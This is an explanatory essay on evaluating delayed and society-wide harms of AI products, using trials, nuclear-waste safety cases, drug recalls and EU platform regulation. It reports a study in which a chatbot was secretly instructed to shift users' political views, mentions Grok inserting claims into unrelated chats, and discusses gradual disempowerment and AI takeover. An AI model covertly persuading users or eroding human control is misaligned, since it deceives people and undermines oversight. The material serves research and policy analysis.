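Suppose a court is about to receive many more claims because of a drafting chatbot, and researchers randomly give the chatbot to some of the people making claims. Users' claims are tidier, so clerks process each one a week faster than a non-user's. But the extra claims lengthen the queue for everybody. The wait in weeks might be

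wait = 30 − T + 7S

where T is 1 for a person who uses the chatbot and 0 for one who does not, and S is the share of potential claimants who use it. Within one court, S is the same for everyone. The trial therefore finds that users wait one week less than non-users and would probably report that the chatbot shortens waits. But if everybody used it, the average wait would rise from 30 weeks to 36. A larger trial would only measure the misleading figure more precisely.

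The blogger squidgetx describes an experiment at a social media company where they used to work. The company turned off its ranking algorithm for a small group of users for a few weeks. Those users spent less time on the platform and skipped more posts, and an internal report treated this as proof that ranking was good for users. But people and publishers had been posting huge amounts of mediocre material because they could rely on the algorithm to sort it. Without any ranking, they might have posted less of it, so the experiment could not show what the platform would have been like if ranking had never existed. The blogger is anonymous, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the account being accurate.

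Allcott and colleagues make a similar point about their own study. If everyone left Facebook, news organisations might cover different things and people might find information in other ways, but paying a few thousand people to leave could not reveal either change. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment from the 2020 election, which removed political advertisements from some users' feeds. That experiment could not show how a ban on those advertisements would change the way candidates campaign, including what they say to people who never open Facebook.

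### When people would pay for everyone to leave

Spillover can also make a product look more valuable than it is. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for a while. Students typically wanted to be paid to leave if their fellow students stayed, but many were willing to pay to have everyone leave, themselves included. They used the platforms partly because being the only one missing was unpleasant.

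Suppose each of 1,000 students would want $50 to leave a platform while the others stayed, but would pay $20 to have everyone leave. An economist who asked only about leaving individually would value the platform at $50,000 to these students. Asking about everyone leaving would show that they would pay a total of $20,000 to be rid of it. Both figures are correct, because the first assumes that the other students stay and the second assumes that everyone leaves.

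The finding limits what a company can infer from its product's popularity. Scientists might pay for a writing tool because their rivals use one, even if they would prefer that nobody had it. But college students may feel this kind of pressure more than other people, and what users would pay reflects only part of the harm to an institution, because a student's answer doesn't include the effect on people who have never used the platform.

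### Comparing whole communities

To include spillover, researchers have to compare places instead of people. Facebook made this possible because it opened at one college in 2004 and then spread to others in stages. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, who wrote the chapter on social media and mental health in CEPR's *The political economy of social media*, used this staggered roll-out to study students' mental health and concluded that Facebook's arrival at a college made it worse.

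The method compares the change at a college that gets Facebook with the change at one still waiting for it. Suppose the share of students reporting symptoms of depression rises from 20 to 25 per cent at the first college and from 18 to 20 per cent at the second. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rises, 3 percentage points. If the surveys cover all students, the estimate includes any effect on those who never joined. The method assumes that without Facebook the first college would have changed as much as the second, which researchers can partly check by comparing the two colleges' trends in earlier years.

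Delayed harm can make this method show a benefit where there is none. Suppose a product harms a college by 2 points in its first year of use and by a total of 5 by the end of its second. College A gets the product a year before college B. In B's first year with the product, harm rises by 2 points at B and by 3 at A. A researcher who uses A as the comparison, because it adopted nothing new that year, will subtract 3 from 2 and conclude that the product reduced harm at B by 1 point. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing new adopters only with places that have not yet adopted. Once every place has the product, no such comparison remains, so the method cannot track harm that takes twenty years to appear.

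A company that controls its own launch can run a better test by randomly choosing which places get the product first and varying the share of people who get it. In the court example, researchers could leave some districts without the chatbot and give it to half the potential claimants in others. Waits would average 30 weeks in the districts without it. In the other districts, users would wait 32.5 weeks and non-users 33.5. The one-week gap between users and non-users is the benefit of using the chatbot, and the extra 3.5 weeks for non-users is the spillover. Real waits grow faster as a court approaches capacity, so the researchers would need to try several shares.

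| Design | Can rule out a large effect on | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a product off for random users | People who stop while others continue | Lasting effects of having used it, and spillover |
| Turn it on for random new users | People who start while others do not | Spillover |
| Compare places during a staggered roll-out | Everyone in a place, if the places were on similar paths | Spillover between places, and harm that appears after the roll-out |
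| Randomise whole places | Everyone in a place | Spillover between places |
| Randomise the share of users in each place | Users and non-users separately | Spillover between places, and the effect of shares nobody tried |

Spillover between places seriously limits trials that randomise towns when the product works over the internet. People in a town without a chatbot still read national newspapers whose reporters use one, and the town's scientists send papers to the same journals as everyone else. Randomising towns could work for small-claims courts, which mostly serve their own area, but not for peer review. Whole disciplines might be a better unit for peer review, but there are too few of them for a good trial.

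### How many people a trial needs

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups, researchers need about

15.7 / d²

people in each group. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the usual 95 per cent standard and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of success. For an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, which can mean a great many extra cases in a large population, the formula gives 15.7 / 0.0004, or about 39,000 people in each group. A 90 per cent chance would take the 53,000 mentioned earlier. Halving the effect quadruples the number.

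Researchers can run a smaller trial if they measure people before it as well as after. If earlier answers predict 80 per cent of the variation in later ones, only 20 per cent is noise, and the trial needs a fifth as many people, or roughly 7,900 per group.

Randomising places increases it, because people in the same town resemble one another and each additional resident adds less information. The number of people rises by a factor of

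1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of people measured in each place and ρ is the share of all variation that comes from differences between places. With 1,000 people per town and a ρ of only 0.01, the factor is about 11, and the 39,000 people become 431,000, spread over 431 towns in each group. Measuring 10,000 people per town instead would hardly help, since the trial would still need nearly 400 towns per group.

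A trial of whole towns can still be the better choice, since the effect it measures includes spillover and may be much larger. If an individual's own use has an effect of 0.02 but everyone's use together has an effect of 0.1, the same formula gives about 18 towns in each group. But a company can't know the size of the combined effect in advance, and a trial of that size that found no effect would not rule out one of 0.02.

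### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

One of the most relevant experiments for AI addresses the fear that a company could quietly instruct its chatbot to change people's politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. In most research on chatbot persuasion, people were paid to discuss a chosen topic with a chatbot that was openly trying to convince them.

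Researchers built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial one and let American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end each member of one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

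Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from about zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) with covert persuasion and by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) with the open conversation.

The main obstacle was getting the argument into conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had talked to the chatbot about basic income. The researchers then added economic news and topic suggestions to every group's home page, but 40 per cent of the covert group still never encountered the subject. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4 per cent of conversations.

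Rarity explains only part of the weak effect, since adjusting for the people the argument never reached only doubles the estimate, to 0.068. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered more openings received 2.4 times as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest openings, but they were no more persuaded. A passing remark about basic income probably persuades much less than a sustained argument. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased than the ordinary group did and were less willing to recommend it, although they used it about as much.

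### What the result supports in a safety argument

Velez and colleagues provide good evidence that a hidden instruction of this kind has at most a modest effect on its users over eight weeks. The upper limit of 3.7 percentage points would meet a regulator's margin of 5, but the company would fail if the margin were 3, even though the best estimate is only 1. The result doesn't support a claim that the effect is negligible, and the researchers say that a shift of this size could matter in a close election.

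It also shows that a company that tested its chatbot only in open debates would record a shift of 21 points and greatly overstate the danger from covert instructions. Counting only how rarely politics comes up could understate the danger, because people's habits may change. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, that found elections or voting came up in about 0.5 per cent of Claude's American conversations in late September 2026. If a safety argument relies on a figure like that, someone has to keep measuring it.

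The 1-point shift among users does not forecast an election result. If 40 per cent of voters used the chatbot, the shift among all voters would be 0.4 points. The chatbot in the experiment also argued against each person's existing view, so it pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions, while a company trying to win a vote would push everyone the same way. Opponents of basic income moved by 0.057 standard deviations and supporters by 0.022, so the outcome would depend on which side the company took and how many people already agreed with that side.

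The choice of basic income, on which few people have firm views, probably exaggerated the effect, as did paying participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. Other choices may have understated it. The instructions were restrained, and the researchers did not train the model to be more persuasive or give it biased sources, as a determined company could. Weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect growing, but the experiment lasted only eight weeks, and people may use the same assistant for years.

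The experiment provides almost no evidence about spillover. If a chatbot made the same argument to 50 million people, some would repeat it to friends who had never used it, and politicians might respond to the change in opinion. Spillover could also work against the company. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, and people noticed quickly. A trial with about a thousand people in the covert group would not produce either reaction.

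Randomising whole towns would measure this spread, but it would mean secretly manipulating their politics, which no ethics committee should approve. A company can instead make a claim about the chatbot's answers. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot tells people, so outsiders could ask it the same questions every week and look for a change in slant. This audit could show whether the chatbot had started making an argument, but not how far the argument spreads.

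## Arguing about harm that will appear years later

An eight-week experiment can't show what a chatbot will do to its users over twenty years, and a company that wants to release the chatbot this year can't wait for a longer experiment. Engineers who bury nuclear waste have a more extreme version of this problem, because they have to argue now that the waste will not harm people living 100,000 years from now, when nobody will be able to hold them accountable for a wrong prediction.

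In October 2026, Finland granted the world's first operating licence for a repository for used nuclear fuel, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). The operator, Posiva, plans to bury about 3,300 canisters on the island of Olkiluoto. Sweden plans a similar repository at Forsmark, and its published rules and calculations show in detail how the safety argument works.

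### One in a million a year

The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (2009) limits the yearly risk of cancer or hereditary harm from a nuclear waste repository to one in a million for a representative member of the most exposed group. It assumes a risk of 7.3 per cent per sievert, the unit for a radiation dose's effect on the body. Dividing one in a million by 0.073 gives a dose limit of about 14 millionths of a sievert a year, compared with about 1,000 millionths from natural background radiation. Nobody can say exactly who the most exposed group will be, so the regulator treats the group as a measure of how well the repository protects people. If the group would consist of only a few people, such as those drinking from one well, a risk of up to one in 100,000 can comply.

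A copper canister with an iron insert, a surrounding layer of clay and about 500 metres of granite separate the fuel from those people. *Post-closure safety for the final repository for spent nuclear fuel at Forsmark* (2022), by the Swedish nuclear waste company SKB, identifies two ways a canister could fail that the company cannot rule out. Groundwater could wash away the clay and corrode the copper, or an earthquake could shift the rock and shear a canister. In the main calculation for corrosion, the average dose peaks at 0.2 millionths of a sievert a year, about a seventieth of the limit.

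SKB also calculated the effects of two failures that it considers impossible, a growing pinhole and crushing by pressure, to find out how much each barrier contributes. The rules similarly require a separate analysis that assumes a key barrier is lost within the first thousand years.

The barriers are not independent. In the corrosion scenario, the rock reduces the dose by only a factor of about three, because the canisters most likely to fail lie on paths where the rock holds back relatively little. An analyst who multiplied the average performance of each barrier would have underestimated the dose. An AI company could make the same mistake by counting a judge's review and a later appeal as two independent protections against bad drafts, since both may be weakest in the same overloaded courts.

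To deal with uncertainty, SKB repeats its calculations with values drawn from plausible ranges, uses several models of the fractures in the rock, and makes pessimistic assumptions where it knows little. The repository has to meet the limit in each assumed future climate, so low risk in a mild climate can't offset high risk in an ice age. A large earthquake might expose one generation to far more than the limit while barely changing the average over a million years, so the regulator also requires SKB to report the risk to that generation.

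The regulator relies less on the calculated risk as the period gets longer:

| Time after closure | What the Swedish rules ask for |
|---|---|
| First 1,000 years | A detailed calculation based on measurements |
| Up to about 100,000 years | A calculated risk, supported by other evidence, such as how well the barriers still work |
| Up to 1 million years | A simplified calculation that illustrates how the repository might behave; strict comparison with the limit is "not meaningful" |

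Outsiders check all this at great length. *SSM's Evaluation of the Long-Term Safety of the Proposed Repository* (Strömberg and Dverstorp, 2014) reports that the Swedish regulator engaged about 30 external experts or organisations. SKB was allowed to correct only factual errors in the international review published as NEA's *The Post-closure Radiological Safety Case for a Spent Fuel Repository in Sweden* (2019). In Finland, the regulator and its experts have spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000 (Xinhua, *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository*, 2026). They gave their opinion more than two years after the ministry had first wanted it, partly because they had found uncertainties whose long-term effects still needed analysis (World Nuclear News, *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review*).

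Work on a safety case continues after approval. After the Swedish government approved the repository, SKB (2023) published a new analysis to include a decade of further research. Posiva must update its long-term safety case within ten years of getting its licence.

### What carries over from rock to society

An argument about an institution could copy much of this. It could set a limit for the people most affected, assume that each protection fails in turn, put less weight on later predictions, and fix a date for redoing the analysis. It could also copy part of the method for studying the future. *Humans and Ecosystems Over the Coming Millennia* (Kautsky, Lindborg and Valentin, 2013) explains that the land at Forsmark is still rising from the sea, so researchers study its older parts to learn what the newer ones will become. Courts that adopted a drafting tool early could similarly show what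 to expect in the rest, though courts differ in more ways than neighbouring stretches of coast.

The main difference is that people, unlike rock, can react to forecasts. Suppose researchers predict that young lawyers will stop reading judgments closely because a chatbot summarises them. Law schools might respond with a compulsory reading exam, and the prediction would fail because people believed it. Or law firms might decide that close reading is a dying skill and stop paying for it, which would make the prediction come true sooner.

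Nuclear waste experts mostly avoid predicting what people will do. The Swedish rules base their scenarios for accidental drilling into the repository on present habits and technology, and keep the results separate from the main risk calculation. Kautsky and colleagues note that regulators also assume that human bodies and the ability to treat cancer will stay the same. These simplifications are reasonable when people enter the calculation only as recipients of the radiation dose. In an argument about courts, the product might cause harm by changing people's habits, so holding those habits constant would assume that the harm doesn't occur.

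A sealed repository is also meant to stay safe without anyone looking after it. But it needs looking after while it is being filled, and Posiva expects to be burying canisters until the 2120s. Posiva's chief executive, Ilkka Poikolainen, named the stability of society as one of the prerequisites for the licence. A safety case about the weakening of institutions can't assume that stability.

### The cost of waiting for the first cases

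Latency is the time between an exposure and the harm it causes. When a product is growing quickly, most of the people it will harm start using it before the first cases appear. Suppose a chatbot starts with a million users, the number doubles every year, and harm appears four years after a person first uses it. By the time the first users show harm, the chatbot has 2⁴ = 16 times as many users, or 16 million. If it harms one user in 1,000, researchers will see 1,000 cases, and another 15,000 will follow even if the company withdraws the product that day. Those 15,000 cases come from committed exposure, which is use that has already happened but whose harm hasn't yet appeared.

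In general, the number of users grows by a factor of

2^(L/D)

where L is the latency and D is the time the number takes to double. With a doubling time of six months, the factor over four years would be 256. Growth slows once most people have the product, but by then most of the population is already committed. Delay after the first cases is expensive too. If the company spends another year confirming the result, the 16 million users become 32 million.

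This calculation assumes that starting to use the product is enough to cause the harm later. If the harm instead takes four years of continuous use, prompt withdrawal would spare nearly everyone except the first million. The same monitoring plan could be adequate for one product and almost useless for another, so the safety case has to include evidence about which kind of harm the product could cause.

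A company could also limit the damage by growing more slowly. Holding the chatbot at a million users for four years would limit the harm to 1,000 cases, but would keep a product that may be harmless from millions of other people. The two-stage limits for diabetes drugs were a compromise between preventing harm and allowing access.

### Promising to catch the harm in time

A company that can't predict a delayed harm can still argue that the harm would be noticed and reversed in time. The harm itself appears too late to serve as a warning, so the company needs a leading indicator, a measure that changes before the harm is visible. For the lawyers, a university could give trainees an unfamiliar judgment each year and ask them to summarise it without help. Any decline should show in their scores long before it shows in the quality of judges.

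Somebody would have to check whether the scores predict skill at judging. Blood sugar, which looked like a sensible early measure for diabetes drugs, did not predict their effects on the heart. Researchers could compare the exam results of today's judges with how often higher courts overturn their rulings. Even a good match would be imperfect evidence, because a chatbot might damage some other skill that the old exams never needed to test.

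The next part is a trigger value, the level of the indicator at which the company must act. It has to allow for the damage that will happen before the response takes effect. Suppose a fall of ten points in the trainees' average score would be intolerable, and scores could fall by at most two points a year. The test takes place once a year, the company needs six months to decide what to do, and better training takes two years to have an effect. Scores could fall by another seven points in those three and a half years, so the trigger has to be a fall of three points.

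Enough trainees must also take the test each year for the company to detect a three-point fall. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a three-point fall is 0.2 standard deviations, and the company needs about 390 trainees in each year's test, by the formula for trial sizes given earlier. If only 100 take it, the company will often miss a fall that meets the trigger.

Repeated testing creates a different problem, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. At the usual standard, a single test of a harmless product gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. Testing a set of data twenty times as it grows raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 25 per cent. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, the American system for monitoring vaccines, sets a stricter standard for each of its weekly tests so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole period stays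 at 5 per cent.

The system found that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox caused about one extra fever-related seizure for every 2,300 toddlers, compared with two separate injections. In 2008, federal advisers dropped their preference for the combined vaccine. The change was easy because doctors could still give the separate injections.

Correcting for repeated tests makes real harm harder to detect. The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent false-alarm rate by the number of tests, which gives 0.25 per cent for each of twenty. Each test then needs about 90 per cent more data to have the same chance of detecting a given effect. Better methods need less extra data, but a company has a reason to prefer a strict correction because it makes alarms rarer. A reviewer should therefore ask how likely the plan is to miss a harm as large as the margin.

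The company also has to promise a specific action in advance and prove that it is still possible. Suppose it promises to withdraw a drafting tool from the courts. To test this, randomly selected courts could work without the tool for a week each year while someone measures the backlog. If the clerks who knew the old procedure have left, withdrawing the tool might close the courts that the withdrawal was supposed to protect. A failed test would refute the claim that harm can be caught in time, even if no harm has appeared.

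### Four years of warnings about rofecoxib

The drug company Merck had much better evidence than an AI company is likely to have, and still acted late. In 1999 it began selling the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx), which was gentler on the stomach than older drugs. A trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis confirmed that advantage in 2000. But 20 people taking rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 4 in a similar-sized group taking an older painkiller, naproxen. The published report left out three of the 20 heart attacks.

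The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck favoured the second explanation, but to account for the whole difference between the two groups, naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

The FDA's advisers discussed the result in February 2001, and the drug's label mentioned it from April 2002. Merck did not withdraw rofecoxib until September 2004, after a trial testing whether it prevented bowel polyps found nearly twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events in people taking the drug as in those taking a placebo. FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate is rough because they applied the risks found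 in trials to the number of people who took the drug.

Peter Jüni and colleagues pooled the trials in 2004 and argued that the evidence had been good enough to act on earlier. They calculated that by the end of 2000 the relative risk of a heart attack was already 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.22 to 4.33. They had the benefit of hindsight, and anyone who had repeated the calculation after every new trial would have needed to correct for repeated testing. Still, a risk of that size in a widely used painkiller warranted more than a change to the label.

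A trigger would have helped even without agreement about naproxen. Merck and the FDA could have agreed in 1999 that if any large trial found a significant excess of heart attacks, Merck would stop advertising the drug and start a placebo trial designed to measure heart risk. They could then have kept arguing about the cause while fewer new patients started the drug.

### The mixed record of adaptive management

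Environmental managers have been making promises of this kind since the 1970s. In adaptive management, they treat a decision as an experiment. They predict its effects, monitor what happens and revise the decision if the prediction was wrong.

Updating models as new data arrive has worked well for managing duck hunting. Since 1995, the US Fish and Wildlife Service has set yearly hunting rules for mallards using several competing models of the population. Each year it compares their predictions with a new count of the birds and gives more weight to the models that came closest. The conditions for this are unusually good because the counts go back decades, and one agency controls the rules and has to make the same decision every year.

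Most attempts at adaptive management have gone worse. In 2007 Carl Walters, one of the method's pioneers, looked back on about 100 attempts and judged most of them failures because nobody had carried out the planned experiment. The few that were carried out had serious problems with monitoring. Walters blamed inadequate funding for monitoring, decision-makers who would not admit to uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to do the work. In 2013, Martin Westgate and two colleagues found 54 projects that claimed to practise adaptive management, but only 13 had published monitoring data and met the researchers' standard for rigour.

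A plan can also include triggers without committing anyone to do much. In California, the pumps that send water to farms and cities can kill the delta smelt, a small protected fish. A 2005 plan set trigger values for the smelt, but crossing one only required a group of scientists to meet and consider making a recommendation, which managers could reject. A federal judge ruled in 2007 that this didn't give reasonable assurance of protection. An AI company makes a similarly weak commitment if it promises only to "review the situation" when an indicator worsens.

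In many of these cases, the people who had to keep the promise would also have had to pay for it. One remedy is to collect the money in advance. World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* (2026) reports that Posiva had to join a national system that sets aside money for managing nuclear waste. An AI company could likewise deposit enough to fund monitoring over the full latency period, so that monitoring would continue even if the company lost interest or went bankrupt.

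### What if people lose the ability to respond?

A promise to catch harm in time can be kept only if someone can still act when the warning comes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could slowly, and perhaps permanently, remove that ability from humanity as a whole.

Kulveit and colleagues think economies, governments and cultures broadly serve people because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials can't ignore them for long, because they might stop cooperating. If AI does most of the work, the government needs them less, and their votes and protests may also count for less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that rely on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and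 can more easily ignore them.

This can happen without any AI system seeking power. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't, and countries competing for military or economic strength face similar pressure. Each step could look like an improvement, with cheaper goods and more efficient public services.

Kulveit and colleagues also explain why the obvious remedies could backfire. If AI takes over most paid work, a government could tax the profits and support everyone. But citizens would then depend on the government for their income, and they would have less power over it because it would no longer depend on their taxes. An action promised in advance could therefore achieve its immediate purpose but weaken another safeguard.

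"Gradual Disempowerment" suggests several indicators, including AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. But it doesn't specify the levels at which human influence would be critically weak, so these indicators can't yet serve as triggers. It also says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

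*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes published in response, objects that slow harms leave people time to act. People might resist a coup or a sudden AI takeover too late, but they could study a gradual decline as it happened and use powerful AI to help fix it. They would also have a strong reason to stop it if everyone were losing control.

The notes also question whether everyone would lose control. When wages disappear, the income goes to the owners of capital, at least some of whom will be human. The leaders of a few countries and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, then cooperate to protect themselves. On this view, the more likely danger is a small group of people gaining extreme power. The notes add that handing decisions to AI could be good for people if it shared their aims and was better at achieving them.

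The objection about time is persuasive for some harms. If a chatbot lengthens the wait for court hearings, the government can hire more judges almost as easily when the wait is long as when it is short. But the objection fails if the harm gradually destroys the means of repairing it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that disempowerment "may subvert our traditional mechanisms for course-correction".

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose damage builds up by 3 units a year. Society can at first repair 10 units a year, but it loses 1 unit of that capacity every year until it begins repairs. If it begins after two years, it has 6 units to clear and can repair 8 a year while 3 more arrive, so it finishes in a little over a year. If it begins after five years, it has 15 units to clear and can repair only 5 a year, so it needs seven and a half years. If it begins after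 seven years, it can repair damage only as fast as new damage arrives, so it never clears the backlog.

The damage in the seventh year is only 40 per cent greater than in the fifth. Someone who tracked the damage but not the capacity to repair it would see no sign that the last chance to recover had passed.

The notes' attempt at the strongest case for gradual disempowerment describes a future in which people have time but don't use it. In that future, the public prefers AI systems that play down the danger and treats warnings as attacks on its status. The notes still rate this threat as less convincing than AI that seeks power or people who seize it. Their guess is that humanity as a whole is a tenth as likely to lose power to well-behaved AI as to suffer one of those other outcomes.

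Neither side has measured whether the capacity to respond is falling. Kulveit and colleagues propose a chain of plausible mechanisms, several of which could turn out to be weak, but a guess in rough notes is little evidence against them. Even if a few powerful people would keep control, as the notes suggest, everyone else would then depend for a remedy on the people with the most to lose from it.

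A company can measure whether people could still manage without its product, even though it can't settle what will happen to humanity. For a drafting tool, it could record how many courts pass the yearly drill and whether the regulator can still inspect the tool without relying on the company's AI. These measures need their own triggers. If the share of courts that can work for a week without the tool falls from 95 to 80 per cent, the company should stop expanding until the share recovers, even if waiting times have never been shorter.

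## How European law tests platforms' arguments about systemic risk

Since 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has required large online platforms to write yearly arguments about slow, society-wide harm, and regulators have begun to object to some of them. TikTok's report on its video feed is the most useful example, because it uses evidence about one kind of video to support a claim about another.

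### What the law requires

The strictest part of the DSA applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Under Article 34, these companies must identify and assess the systemic risks that come from the design of a service, the way it works and the way people use it. A systemic risk here is a society-wide risk, and the law lists four groups:

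- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including media freedom
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- harm to public health, children, and physical and mental wellbeing, as well as gender-based violence

A company repeats the assessment every year and before it launches a feature that is likely to change the risks. Under Article 35, the company must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found, such as changing the design or default settings. According to the European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together national regulators, companies must also consider how those measures affect rights such as free expression.

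Article 34 doesn't mention courts or peer review. Harm to courts could still be covered under fundamental rights, since the EU's Charter guarantees a hearing within a reasonable time. A tool that made everyone wait longer for a hearing would arguably affect that right. Harm to peer review isn't as obviously covered.

Outsiders check the company's work in two ways. Every year, an independent auditor paid by the company examines whether it has met its duties. The audit firm KPMG (2026) notes that two services due for their first audit in 2025, the shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX, had not published a report by December.

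Article 40 also lets researchers vetted by regulators request a company's internal data to study systemic risks or test whether the company's measures work. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, give the example of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group investigating whether Google's AI-written summaries take readers away from news sites. A safety case about the press would need evidence of this kind, since Google can count clicks to all publishers, who each see only their own visitors.

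However, in October 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, provisionally found that researchers' access to data did not really work at TikTok and some other platforms, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*.

### How this compares with a safety case

| Part | Safety case | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The system is safe enough, by a stated limit | The company rates each risk, and the law sets no limit |
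| Argument | Explains why the evidence supports the claim | Describes risks and measures, then gives a rating |
| Evidence | About outcomes | Measures must be "effective", but the law doesn't specify how to show it |
| Scope | A stated use in a stated setting | The whole service, including how people actually use it |
| Comparison | Often the world without the system | Usually the same service without its safeguards |
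| Review | Before the system goes into use | Mostly afterwards, by auditors and regulators |
| If the evidence is inconclusive | The system stays out of use | The service keeps running |

The DSA is better than many safety cases on scope, because a company can't exclude a harmful use by forbidding it in its terms and conditions. Another advantage is that the reports are published, so critics can compare one year's report with the next.

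Platforms usually compare a risk before and after their safeguards, which is a weak test because it leaves out what would happen without the platform. Suppose a video app with no safeguards would give 100,000 more teenagers serious sleep problems, and its safeguards prevent 40,000 of these cases. The company can report a 40 per cent reduction, even though 60,000 more teenagers have serious sleep problems than if the app didn't exist.

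The law also requires each company to assess only its own services, so nobody has to assess the combined effect of all the companies' services. The European Board for Digital Services comes closest with its yearly report on the most common risks. The second report drew on assessments from 23 platforms and two search engines, but it mainly lists risks and measures. The Board does not name any measure as good practice, and it warns companies not to treat the report as guidance on how to comply.

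### How TikTok reached "medium"

TikTok selects videos for each user's For You feed partly based on what they have watched and liked. Someone who lingers on videos about dieting will get more of them. In its 2025 risk report, TikTok calls this "Concentrated Content" and accepts that repeated viewing may harm wellbeing even if every video follows the rules, according to Isola's *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026). The main countermeasure is dispersion, software meant to keep the feed from showing similar videos in a row.

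TikTok puts this risk in a group called "Online Engagement Risks", along with spending too long on the app, comparing oneself with others and copying dangerous challenges. It gives the whole group a single rating that covers both adults and children. It rates severity as medium-high and probability as "likely", which gives an overall risk of medium-high before mitigation and medium afterwards.

A single rating for several risks can hide a failure to reduce one of them. If TikTok eliminated dangerous challenges but did nothing about repetition, the group's rating might still fall from medium-high to medium. TikTok also doesn't say how much repetition it tolerates, so it is hard to think of a result that would prove "medium" wrong.

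The evidence for the lower rating includes the number of videos that TikTok removed after users reported them. Between July 2024 and March 2025, TikTok removed 20,766 such videos under its policy on suicide and self-harm and 57,325 under its policy on dangerous activities and challenges (quoted in Chapman and Steinberg, *Measuring Risk*, 2026).

As Isola points out, dispersion acts on videos that TikTok does not remove. Suppose the feed shows a fifteen-year-old 60 dieting videos in one evening, all within the rules. If TikTok doubled its removals, she would still see all 60. The removal figures are hard to interpret even as evidence about rule-breaking videos, because a rise could mean that TikTok got better at finding them or that people posted more.

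TikTok also reported that 2,619,937 people in the EU had filtered out particular keywords or hashtags. That is at most about 6 per cent of TikTok's users, because this part of the law covers only platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. The figure also doesn't show whether the filter changed what those people saw.

A testable claim about dispersion might be that no more than 1 per cent of users aged 13 to 17 who watch three dieting videos to the end will get more than ten further dieting videos in their next 100 recommendations. TikTok could check this from its own records. To measure how much dispersion contributed to the result, it would need to compare users whose recommendations were dispersed with similar users whose recommendations were not.

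TikTok may already have the data for such a comparison. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, which showed that TikTok had kept about 10 per cent of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.

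Nobody can tell from one death whether the changes would have prevented it. Comparing the whole group with other users could show how much the changes reduced repetition, and perhaps whether they reduced harm. The case also shows why a company that withholds a safety measure from some users should decide in advance when the test will end and what result would end it early.

Other ratings have similar gaps. TikTok also rates its remaining risk to fundamental rights as medium, and ECNL (2026), a group that works on civil-society law, found no substantive information on how the company reached that rating. Two advocacy groups, Liberties and EPD, compared the first and second rounds of published reports from all the large platforms. They found no substantive progress on elections and public debate, the subject closest to institutional erosion (*From First to Second Iteration*).

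### What the companies measured for themselves

Platforms have much better figures than the ones they publish. American lawsuits, including the one that led to the Los Angeles verdict, have made some of these figures public, and Chapman and Steinberg compared the disclosed figures with the European risk reports.

TikTok's internal studies found that 19 per cent of users aged 13 to 15, and 25 per cent of those aged 16 and 17, were active between midnight and 5 a.m. The Commission later said that TikTok's risk assessment had disregarded an important indicator, the time minors spend on the app at night. The American figures are mostly undated and may not match European habits, but they show that TikTok knew how to measure minors' night-time use.

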